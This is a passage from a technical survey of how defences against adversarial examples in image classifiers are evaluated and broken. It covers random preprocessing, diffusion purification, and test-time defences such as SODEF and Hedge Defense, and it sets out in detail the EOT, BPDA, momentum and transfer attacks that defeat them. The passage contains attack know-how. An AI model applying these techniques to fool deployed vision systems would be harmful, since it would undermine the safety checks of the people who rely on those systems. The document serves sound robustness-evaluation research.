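The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, about eight times the attacker's usual limit. The steps after it contain no randomness. ADP repeats the procedure ten times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's probabilities.

Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their strongest attack combined PGD with EOT and used BPDA, replacing the purification with the identity in the backward pass. Croce and colleagues pointed out that BPDA was unnecessary because ordinary backpropagation works through every part of this defence. Their attack took only ten APGD steps but averaged each gradient over 200 draws, and it reduced robust accuracy to 33.7% on 1,000 images.

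This attack changed the gradient, the number of draws and the search algorithm, so the 36-point fall doesn't measure the value of averaging alone. Lee and Kim's later tests suggest that the gradient mattered more. Their BPDA attack left ADP close to the published figure, while direct gradients again lowered it to about 33%. Running BPDA with 200 draws would show how much the extra draws help without a better gradient. They probably help little, because averaging removes random error but not the error from ignoring the purifier, which is the same on every draw.

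### Random defences that fall to ordinary PGD

Evaluators had come to treat EOT as a requirement for any random defence. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether it was necessary. They first attacked a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, using 50 gradients per image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, PGD succeeded every time, both with ten steps that each averaged the gradient over five random rotations and with 50 steps that each used one rotation. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, both versions succeeded on 99.0% of the photographs.

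They then repeated published attacks on five defences that other researchers had broken with EOT. They set the number of draws to one, adjusted the number of steps, and in three cases also made the steps smaller.

| Defence | Steps × draws in the published attack | Success | Steps with a single draw | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
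| Xie and colleagues, random resizing | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues, random pruning of activations | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues, discontinuous activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues, detection by a statistical test | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Attacking random resizing took 200 gradients, compared with 30,000 in the published attack. The randomness in these defences seems to have done little to stop an ordinary attack with sensible settings. Only the first two defences in the table preprocess the image at random, so the table provides limited evidence about random transformations, but the rotation test supports the same conclusion.

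EOT did help against stronger randomness. Gao and colleagues attacked a randomised-smoothing classifier that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and again required a particular wrong label. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, but on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. Both versions used the same number of gradients, so the way they were divided between steps and draws affected the success rate, contrary to the simple bound. Gao and colleagues still recommend starting with standard attacks and tuning them, because using a complicated attack can hide that a simple one would have been enough.

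### Barrage of Random Transforms

Developers responded to EOT by adding more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues published Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), BaRT picks transformations at random from ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and colour changes, and applies them in a random order with random settings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents BaRT as a reply to EOT, based on the reasoning that the number of combinations grows exponentially, so no attacker can prepare for all of them. There are 6.4 million ways to choose and order five of 25 transformations, even before counting their settings.

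The standard error of EOT depends only on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker averages, so the number of combinations is a poor measure of how hard a defence is to attack. A defence with billions of combinations is easy to attack if most of them respond to a perturbation in much the same way.

Raff and colleagues did test BaRT with EOT. They used BPDA for the gradient, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation, and claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues re-examined the claim using their own version of BaRT, built for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Raff and colleagues had helped them with details but could not release the code or the trained model. The attack took 40 PGD steps with EOT and could change each colour value by up to 16/255.

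| Gradient through the transformations | BaRT with 26 transformations | BaRT with the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| BPDA, mostly with trained imitations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity in place of every transformation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, BPDA elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% (all exact) |

The trained imitations gave a weaker attack than ignoring the transformations, so part of BaRT's apparent robustness came from poor imitations rather than randomness. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the imitations failed. Each output pixel of the imitating network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network can't reproduce a crop that moves content across a 224-pixel image. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had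 already altered. And one bad imitation in a chain can spoil the gradient for all the others.

#### Getting more from the same draws

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to make a defence based on random transformations as strong as possible. They kept only transformations with usable gradients, replaced some others with smooth substitutes, and used an automatic search to tune the settings for robustness. The tuned defence had 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette under the usual EOT attack, but 6.34% under their own attack.

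They got there with three changes. Ordinary EOT computes the loss on each run and averages the losses. Their attack averages the class scores first, then maximises the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one:

$$\max_{c\ne y}\bar f_c-\bar f_y,\qquad \bar f=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m f(x+\delta;r_j)$$

The first change avoids the vanishing gradients of the cross-entropy loss. The second gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the network's skip connections, which carry signals past blocks of layers. Researchers developed this technique for transfer attacks. It also suits attacks on a random defence, because such a defence resembles a large collection of related models, and the attacker sees only a few of them but has to fool the rest.

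The third is momentum. The attacker moves along a running total *v* of gradients, $v\leftarrow\mu v+\hat g$, where $\hat g$ is the latest gradient and μ is below 1. With μ at 0.9, the total covers roughly the last ten steps, which amounts to averaging over ten times as many draws without computing any new ones. The best μ varied between settings, so they combined several running totals with different values of μ.

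| Attack on the tuned defence, ten draws per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual EOT | about 70% |
| New loss and skip-connection weighting, without momentum | 51% |
| Combined momentum with the usual loss | 23% |
| All three changes | 6% |

Among the losses and weightings compared, those whose gradients varied least between draws gave the strongest attacks. The attacks also needed many steps, since accuracy took more than 1,000 to level off. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the usual EOT attack reduced a similar defence's accuracy to 33.83% and the new one reduced it to 29.91%.

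Sitawarin and colleagues also combined the tuned transformations with adversarial training, using 50 steps of their attack. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 29.91% to 41.30%, less than the 45.30% of a standard adversarially trained network without random transformations. On Imagenette robust accuracy reached only 8.68%, probably because 50 steps are far too few to find strong adversarial examples for training. They advise developers to use only differentiable transformations, so that others can evaluate the result.

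### Why training for the randomness weakens it

BaRT's random transformations also damage ordinary images, so a developer usually trains the classifier on transformed images to recover its accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. They call a classifier *F* invariant to a transformation $t_\theta$ with random settings θ if

$$F(t_\theta(x))=F(x)\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and every }x$$

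If this holds for every possible image, including attacked ones, the transformation never changes a prediction and therefore cannot correct a mistake.

Real classifiers are only partly invariant, so Gao and colleagues prove a version for partial invariance in a very simple setting. The input is a single number. Two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and inputs from class *y* follow a normal distribution with mean *y* and variance 1. The classifier predicts the sign of the input, and the attacker may move the input by up to ε. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ². The developer can restore accuracy by moving the decision threshold from 0 to 1, which represents retraining, and by taking a majority vote over many draws of θ. The theorem states that the robustness the defence provides strictly decreases as these changes make the classifier more invariant.

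"Robustness" here means the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution and write $\Phi'(z)=\Phi(z/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$. The four stages then have the following robustness:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)}}_{\text{no defence}}\quad \underbrace{\frac{\Phi'(-\varepsilon)+\Phi'(2-\varepsilon)}{\Phi'(0)+\Phi'(2)}}_{\text{random shift}}\quad \underbrace{\frac{\Phi'(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi'(1)}}_{\text{retrained}}\quad \underbrace{\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)}}_{\text{retrained, with vote}}$$

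The last expression equals the first because the random shifts cancel out in a large vote, leaving the original classifier. The table gives the values for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, along with ordinary robust accuracy, which also counts the inputs that were misclassified before the attack.

| Stage | Accuracy without attack | Correct inputs that survive the attack | Ordinary robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
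| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column falls from 85.7% to 82.2% as invariance returns, which is consistent with the theorem, but the last column rises. By the usual definition, the random shift never made this classifier more robust than it was without a defence. The shift mostly caused errors that an attacker would otherwise have had to cause, and the predictions it left correct were harder to change. This fits Gao and colleagues' remark that the observed robustness results from errors the defence introduces, and it makes the case against the defence stronger than the theorem alone does.

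They found the same pattern in real networks. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and compared attacks before and after training the classifier on transformed images. Training raised accuracy on clean images above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When the defence was random noise at high levels, forcing a particular wrong label was almost impossible before training and much easier afterwards. These success rates exclude images that already gave the result the attacker wanted, so part of the apparent protection before training may come from the same effect as in the table.

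In the blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues write that they found no evidence that these defences work in the white-box setting, with the exception of randomised smoothing, which supports certificates. They accept that noise hampers an attacker who can send only a limited number of queries. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concluded from broken defences that randomness rarely helps unless the design has a principled reason for including it.

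### How much randomness contributes to diffusion purification

Liu and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion for diffusion purifiers. Nie and colleagues had attributed DiffPure's robustness mainly to its added noise, which makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart. To measure how much unpredictability contributes, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use in the final test. They tested the smaller version of DiffPure on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

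| Random numbers the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Those added before denoising | 45.41% |
| Those added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of them | 16.80% |

Without the purifier, the classifier scored 0.00%. They also tested a version that adds noise before denoising but none during it. When the attacker knew that initial noise, this version lost almost all its robustness. They conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly rely on randomness to keep the attacker away from the most effective direction, and that the purification itself is weak.

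Knowing the draws in advance is always an advantage:

$$\mathbb E_r\Big[\min_\delta\mathbf 1\big[f(x+\delta;r)\text{ is right}\big]\Big]\;\le\;\min_\delta\Pr_r\big[f(x+\delta;r)\text{ is right}\big]$$

On the left, the attacker picks the perturbation after seeing the draw, while on the right the attacker must use one perturbation for all draws. If the defence had ten equally likely draws, each of which could be defeated but no two by the same perturbation, the left side would be zero and the right side 90%.

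The measured gap of 30 points therefore reflects partly real disagreement between the draws and partly the difficulty of searching with noisy gradients. The 47.27% came from the attack that used less compute, and the stronger attack had already lowered it to 41.02%. The 16.80% would probably also fall with a longer search.

Liu and colleagues tried to separate sampling error from real disagreement between the gradients for different draws. They used a fixed set of 128 noise patterns, all known to the attacker, so the average gradient over the set was exact. A perturbation along this average still raised the loss much less than one made for a single known pattern. This is evidence of real disagreement, but the perturbation came from a single gradient step. A search of 100 steps might find one that works on most of the patterns, so the experiment doesn't justify their claim that an attacker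 can't defeat different draws at once.

The table is also relevant to the frozen version of DiffPure that Lucas and colleagues tested, which kept 67% robust accuracy. They describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random part and reset the seed for that noise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, knowing the starting noise made a difference of less than two points, and the noise during denoising mattered much more. If the later noise stayed random in the frozen version, the defence was not deterministic. If the seed fixed that noise too, the 67% is probably an artefact of a weaker attack.

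### Whether the two findings conflict

Although their conclusions differ, both groups attribute the protection to variation between runs, and neither credits these defences with the kind of robustness that adversarial training gives. Liu and colleagues also found that adding more randomness to the denoising improved robust accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images, the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe.

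They differ on what happens when a purifier recovers its accuracy. In the one-dimensional setting, a vote over many runs restores the original classifier and its original robustness. If the same happened with DiffPure, a vote should reduce robust accuracy to about zero, because the original classifier has essentially no robustness. Du, Hill and Cai's vote over 50 runs lowered it only slightly, to 42.75%.

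The theorem does not carry over to DiffPure because its one-dimensional setting leaves out effects that may help DiffPure. When the input is a single number, it can only move up or down, and the attacker's best move is the same for every random draw. Knowing the draws would therefore not help the attacker, whereas the smaller version of DiffPure lost 30 points when the attacker knew them. Voting over the draws also restores the original one-dimensional threshold exactly. With 3,072 colour values, the average over many noisy, denoised copies is a new classifier that can be more robust than the underlying one.

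Accuracy on clean images also requires a defence to be invariant to its own randomness only on those images, not on attacked ones. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest that a future defence might confine its variability to adversarial inputs, and DiffPure does so to some extent. From the *DiffHammer* results, the share of images classified correctly on all ten runs was 84% of the single-run accuracy for clean images and 53% for attacked ones.

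The results are compatible. Random transformations such as rotation and cropping gave little protection, apparently because one perturbation works for most draws. Draws of a diffusion purifier seem to differ more, and some robustness has so far survived attacks that average over them. But a vote over 50 runs is nearly deterministic, so little of its 42.75% can come from the attacker not knowing the next draw. Lucas and colleagues may therefore be right that a developer could get the same robustness without randomness at test time.

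A direct test would freeze 50 noise patterns, average the predictions over them, and give all 50 to an attacker with exact gradients. If robust accuracy stayed near 40%, the protection would come from the averaging, and the defence could drop its randomness, which would make it easier to evaluate. With 100 attack steps, and 100 denoising steps per noise pattern at each one, the test would take 500,000 denoising steps forwards and backwards for every image.

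## Comparing the defence with the model it protects

Many dynamic defences wrap a classifier that is already robust, so a high score under attack may owe nothing to the defence. In one test on CIFAR-10, a defence called Hedge Defense had 61.0% robust accuracy, but the adversarially trained network inside it had 63.0% on its own. The more useful figure is the gain over the static model:

$$G=\mathrm{RA}(\text{defence})-\mathrm{RA}(\text{static model})$$

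An evaluator has to estimate both terms with attacks, and each attack may overestimate robustness by an unknown amount. If the overestimate is $s_D$ for the defence and $s_S$ for the static model, the measured gain is

$$\hat G=G+(s_D-s_S)$$

Apart from sampling error, a measured robust accuracy can only be too high, but a measured gain over the static model can be too high or too low. In practice the measured gain is usually too high, because standard attacks work well on static networks and badly on dynamic defences. Running the same attack on both doesn't correct this. Under AutoAttack, DENT+ appeared to gain 22.8 points over its static model, but almost all of that gain disappeared under attacks better suited to DENT+.

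### Nine defences and their static models

Croce and colleagues made this comparison for nine defences that other researchers proposed between 2020 and 2022. They used the developers' code and trained weights where these were public, and otherwise rebuilt the defence. They looked for the attack that worked best on each defence, measured the static model as well, and compared running times. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the limit was 2/255.

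| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Static model alone | Gain in points | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, a differential-equation layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 | 2× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 | 40× |
| Contrastive purifier by Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 | 407× |
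| ATLD+, which makes one corrective step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | +4.9 | 4× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | +5.6 | 59× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 | 518× |
| ADP, by Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | +33.7 | 176× |

All nine reported figures were too high, and for four defences the new figure was less than half the old one. (The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from Croce and colleagues' repeat of the developers' test. The developers themselves had reported 50%.)

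The first five defences in the table protect adversarially trained networks, and none made its network more robust. The other four protect networks with little or no robustness. All four added some, but the results were still well below what adversarial training achieves. A large gain over an unprotected classifier is therefore weak evidence for a defence, since the developer could have trained the classifier adversarially instead.

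Croce and colleagues conclude that four of the defences weakened the network they were meant to protect. The evidence is strongest for AID-purifier, which lost 5.5 points. The other three lost between one and two points, and most of the tests used 1,000 images. If SODEF changed the outcome on 70 of those images, for example, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 16 images, and the measured loss was 17. There is stronger evidence that these defences brought no gain than that they did harm.

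### Transfer attacks and images that come back clean

A transfer attack takes the least computation of any attack on a dynamic defence. The attacker computes adversarial images on the static model and then submits them to the full defence. This avoids the problems of differentiating through the defence and takes no more computation than attacking an ordinary network. Many developers tested their defences this way, but they often took the images from AutoAttack, which was not designed to produce images for transfer attacks.

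AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails, which probably affected the offline test of DENT. It also returns the clean image when the classifier was already wrong. This does no harm if an evaluator only wants to count the static model's failures, but it can spoil a transfer test. The static network inside SODEF correctly labels 85.48% of clean images and 53.69% under AutoAttack. The attack therefore fails on 53.69% of the images and skips the 14.52% that were already misclassified, so about 68% of the supposedly adversarial images are unchanged.

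The error nearly always inflates the defence's score. Let *A* be the share of images on which the static model withstands the attack. AutoAttack returns these images unperturbed, so the defence will classify almost all of them correctly. The defence may also correct a share *R* of the images that fooled the static model, because AutoAttack stops strengthening a perturbation once it produces a wrong label. The defence's score is therefore about *A* + *R*. This score ignores the share *B* of images whose perturbation did not quite fool the static model but would have fooled the defence. A proper transfer attack measures *A* + *R* − *B*, which can be lower than *A*.

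#### SODEF

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) introduced SODEF, the network with a differential-equation layer that RobustBench admitted. The layer sits between the part that extracts features from an image and the part that assigns the label. Training places the features near stable equilibrium points. If a small perturbation displaces the features slightly, they should return to these points, so the effect of the perturbation should fade.

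Croce and colleagues first tested SODEF on images that AutoAttack had produced against the static network, and SODEF scored 60.9%. They then ran APGD for 100 steps with three losses, and kept the images with the highest loss whether or not they had fooled the static network. SODEF scored 52.2% on these, 1.7 points below the static network. When the limit was on the total size of the perturbation (the ℓ₂ norm) instead of on each colour value, the second attack reduced SODEF's score from 66.8% to 58.2%, compared with 59.1% for the static network.

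In a separate experiment by SODEF's developers, PGD aimed directly at SODEF left it with 55.59% accuracy, but adversarial images computed on an ordinary network lowered this to 34%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with access to SODEF's own gradients should do at least as well as one without it. The developers suggested that the differential equation might be masking the gradient, but stressed that SODEF still did better than similar networks.

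The developers reported a robust accuracy of 71.28% for the larger version on RobustBench. Croce and colleagues lowered this to 65.02% with a transfer attack, and to the 64.20% that RobustBench lists by also counting AutoAttack's successes. The static network inside this version has a robust accuracy of 66.56%.

#### The contrastive purifier

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, observe that an attack on a classifier also disturbs other information in the image. They train a small extra network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. This task uses a contrastive loss, which needs no human labels. At test time, the defence changes the image by up to 16/255 to lower this loss, then classifies it.

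On their best network, the defence appeared to raise accuracy by 7.6 points under AutoAttack (from 60.22% to 67.79%) but by only 2.9 points under a simpler attack by Carlini and Wagner (from 60.90% to 63.83%). They had computed both attacks on the static model, where AutoAttack was the stronger of the two. It was weaker than the simpler attack against the defence, as one would expect if most of its images were clean.

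When Croce and colleagues transferred AutoAttack's output, they measured a robust accuracy of 67.0%, close to the published figure. It was 63.9% when they transferred the images on which APGD had reached the highest loss. When they attacked the whole defence, using BPDA and averaging over 16 random draws, it fell to 58.4%. The static model had 59.4%, so the apparent gain went from 7.6 points to 4.5 and then to −1.0. They used batches of 50 images instead of 512 to save memory, which may have weakened the defence a little, although the transfer results hardly changed.

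Mao and colleagues had also tested an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker maximised

$$L_c(x)-\lambda L_s(x)$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss and $L_s$ the contrastive loss. The idea was to fool the classifier while keeping the contrastive loss low, so that the defence would find nothing to correct. Accuracy was lowest at λ = 0, when the attacker ignored the defence, and they concluded that taking the defence into account does not pay. But the attacker doesn't need a low contrastive loss. The defence can change the image as much as its rules allow, provided the result still gets the wrong label. The BPDA attack searched for images of that kind.

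#### Other ways a transfer attack can mislead

The static model isn't always the best source for a transfer attack. Against ATLD+, images computed on its own static network worked less well than images computed on a different adversarially trained network. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the static network's gradients were misleading. The defence makes a single differentiable step, so they attacked the whole defence directly, using APGD with 100 restarts. This produced the 12.6% in the table.

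AutoAttack also selects adversarial images badly when the model is random, because it judges each image from a single run, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*. Their modified version evaluates candidates 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy, which raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points. This could explain part of the 20-point gap between AutoAttack and PGD that *ADBM* found with exact gradients on the five-step DiffPure.

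### A defence that cannot change the label

For Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, the starting point was that attacks work by lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Their defence does the reverse. It takes the label $\hat y(x)$ that the classifier *f* already predicts, looks for a change γ that makes the classifier more confident in it, and classifies the changed image:

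$$g(x)=f(x+\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\arg\min_{\zeta}L\big(f(x+\zeta),\hat y(x)\big)$$

The defence takes two gradient steps of 0.15 (about 38/255) each. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to raise the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 60.53% to 79.21%.

The defence has no access to the correct label, so it reinforces wrong predictions as well as right ones. Once the predicted class has a probability above one half, no other class can be more probable. The defended classifier *g* therefore gives every image, attacked or not, the same label as *f*, and the two have the same robust accuracy. (A large step occasionally changes a label, but Croce and colleagues report that this is rare and disappears with smaller steps.) The true gain is zero, so the measured gain of 18.7 points came entirely from the difference between $s_D$ and $s_S$.

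AutoAttack overestimated the defence's robustness because the defence makes the classifier assign almost all the probability to one class for nearly every input. The loss then hardly changes as the image changes, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. The nearly constant loss also makes Square Attack less effective, because that attack compares class scores even though it doesn't use gradients.

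Alfarra and colleagues recognised that any image that fools the static model also fools the defence. They called an attacker who exploits this the least realistic kind, and argued that robustness to black-box attacks matters more because companies often offer a classifier online without revealing how it works. The defence looked impressive against a black-box attack with 10,000 queries per image, raising an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7%.

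However, that attack used the class scores, which an attacker can ignore. Croce and colleagues tried RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. Robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. So the defence fails even in the black-box setting, at least against an attacker who can send that many queries. Alfarra and colleagues' label-only test had given 86.0% for both versions, close to the 88.0% on clean images. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's group used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too soon.

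The 66.6% is still a loose upper bound. APGD on the static model reduced both versions to 63.7%, and because both versions predict the same labels, AutoAttack's 60.53% for the static model also applies to the defence.

### Hedge Defense

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, noticed that a little random noise often restores the correct label of an adversarial image. Hedge Defense replaces the noise with a calculated change. It starts from a random point and takes 20 gradient steps, staying within 8/255 of the input, to increase the sum of the losses for all *C* classes:

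$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}-\log f_c(x)=C\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(u\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\text{constant}$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of class *c*, and the KL divergence measures how far the prediction is from *u*, which gives every class the same probability. The defence therefore changes the image to make the prediction less uniform. Wu and colleagues argue that this favours the correct class because adversarial training makes that class's loss change slowly around an image. If the defence attacks all the classes together, the loss for the wrong classes should rise faster.

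One paper reported that its defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%, a gain of 6.5 points. The gain fell to 2.5 points when an image counted as a failure if any of nine attacks succeeded. All the attacks were computed on the static model, on the principle that a defence shouldn't interfere while the attacker is working, since attacks made through the defence were much weaker. An evaluator should run attacks both on the static model and through the defence, and use whichever works better on each image, because attacks through the defence cannot be assumed to stay weak.

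Their results also show how fragile transferred images can be. An ordinary network with no adversarial training had 0.04% accuracy under FAB, the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Adding random noise to FAB's finished images raised this to 84.37%, but the noise had not made the network robust, since its accuracy under PGD was 0.00% with or without noise. FAB's images lay just across the boundary between two classes, so almost any disturbance could return them to the correct side.

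The code for Hedge Defense was not public, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version. They used BPDA and four random draws to attack a copy that took five steps instead of 20, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. The last column counts an image as a failure if either this attack or the transfer from the static model succeeded.

| Adversarially trained network | Static model | Hedge Defense, transfer from the static model | Hedge Defense, both attacks |
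|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

Apparent gains of 2.9 to 9.1 points shrank to between −2.0 and 0.2. The same tests also isolate the effect of AutoAttack's default, which is to return clean images after failed attacks. On the first network, the transfer gave 69.2% with this default and 65.9% when the software instead returned the images with the highest loss.

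### AID-purifier and the exception on house numbers

AID-Purifier adds a small network that uses the signals in two layers of the classifier to estimate how likely an image is to be adversarial. At test time, the defence changes the image in ten gradient steps to lower that estimate. In *AID-Purifier*, Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) reported accuracy gains of one or two percentage points for a standard adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they reported an increase from 22.63% to 49.85%.

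Croce and colleagues compared transfer attacks with a direct attack that combined APGD and BPDA:

| Dataset and limit | AID-purifier, transfer attack | AID-purifier, direct attack | Static model | Gain in points under the direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.3% | 18.2% | 23.3% | −5.1 |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 62.0% | 29.1% | 10.5% | +18.6 |

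On the first two datasets, the purifier gave the attacker a new way to cause mistakes. On SVHN, it still showed a gain after a longer attack, with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, lowered its robust accuracy to 25.0%. This is the only case in the study where a defence seemed to improve an adversarially trained network, but that network was unusually poor. The purifier reportedly also raised the network's accuracy on clean images by 22 points, so something had almost certainly gone wrong in training. Croce and colleagues say that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40% robust accuracy and 86% clean accuracy on this dataset. A real gain over the static model can therefore reflect a poor choice of model.

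### Counting the cost of inference

The simplest way to express how much a defence slows prediction is to count the forward and backward passes through its networks. But the number of passes is a poor guide to the running time:

| Defence | Passes for one prediction | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 3 forward, 2 backward | 8× |
| Closed-loop control | 5 forward, 4 backward | 59× |
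| Hedge Defense | 21 forward, 20 backward | 46× |
| ADP | 10 through the classifier, 200 through the purifying network | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | 111 forward, 110 backward | 518× |

Closed-loop control needs fewer than a quarter as many passes as Hedge Defense, but it slowed its static model by a larger factor. It does other work between passes, and its static network was smaller. The anti-adversary code also ran an unnecessary forward pass. Croce and colleagues warn that hardware and code quality affect these ratios too, so a useful report would give the pass counts, the time per image and the batch size.

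Developers sometimes choose comparisons that make their defence look better. Hwang and colleagues call AID-purifier light because it took 0.59 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while an older purifier, PixelDefend, took 40.54 seconds. But AID-purifier was 40 times slower than the static classifier.

Wu and colleagues argue that the amount of computation Hedge Defense requires is acceptable because the defender needs only as much as the attacker. But the defender has to run the defence on every image that arrives, while the attacker needs computation only for the images under attack. A website that receives one adversarial upload in a million would run the defence on the other 999,999 as well.

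A slow defence also slows attacks, and Croce and colleagues suggest that this could become an advantage. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) takes up the idea, as its title indicates. For Hedge Defense, the attacker's extra computation was moderate. The attack through the five-step copy took 250 iterations with four draws each, or about 12,000 passes per image. This is 24 times the 500 passes used by the same attack on the static model, while the defender's own predictions became 46 times slower. Transfer attacks avoid the extra computation altogether. Slower attacks also make evaluations less reliable, because an evaluator with limited computing time will stop before finding the best perturbation.

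### A static rival with the same computation

Comparing a defence only with the model inside it leaves out other ways to use the same computation. A developer who can accept predictions that are 46 times slower could instead run a larger adversarially trained network, or average the outputs of several networks.

The Hedge Defense tests allow a rough comparison. Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 had 63.0% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues used a network from the same group that had 66.16%, and its accuracy on clean images suggests that it was the larger WideResNet-70-16. That network has 2.5 times as many layers, each 1.6 times as wide, so it needs about 6.4 times the computation, which grows with the square of the width. About six times the computation therefore raised the static network's robust accuracy by about three points, while Hedge Defense used 46 times the computation and lowered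 robust accuracy by two points.

This comparison leaves out the computation used in training, which dynamic defences are meant to reduce. Someone who can't retrain a classifier, or who needs predictions for only a few images, could reasonably accept slow inference. For them the existing static model is the right comparison, but in the 2022 study no defence improved an adversarially trained model except on SVHN. For a service that handles millions of images, inference soon accounts for most of the total computation, and a static model that uses the same amount of computation at inference is the fairer comparison. Croce and colleagues call for developers to measure gains against computation but did not run a test that matched the two models' computation.

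The nine defences are now several years old. Later comparisons with static models are not encouraging so far, though newer defences might do better. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training worked better without random transformations than with them. The static network inside Mao and colleagues' defence had 59.4% robust accuracy with a single forward pass, compared with 55.82% for Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier.

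## Checking whether an attack has failed for reasons other than robustness

When a defence scores far above its static model, an evaluator can often tell whether the attack was faulty without having a better one. The evaluator can look for results that a working attack would not produce, or run the attack on a model with a known weakness.

### Warning signs

Four results suggest that an attack has failed:

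- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then keep searching, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, its later gradients are probably misleading or its steps are the wrong size.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. Extra knowledge should never weaken an attack, so the gradients are probably leading the search astray.
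- Accuracy stays high as the budget grows. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, and a deterministic defence then has to give them all the same label. On CIFAR-10 it can be right at most 10% of the time. With no limit, the attacker can substitute a photograph from another class, so accuracy should reach zero.
- The loss is still rising or jumping about when the attack stops. A longer or steadier search would probably do more damage.

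Croce and colleagues built the second of these checks into AutoAttack because of a network by Xiao and colleagues. This network keeps only the largest signals in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch signals on or off. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, but more than ten points of the fall came from Square Attack, its black-box part, which runs last. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. The true figure was probably even lower, because the attacks that Gao and colleagues repeated broke this type of network almost every time.

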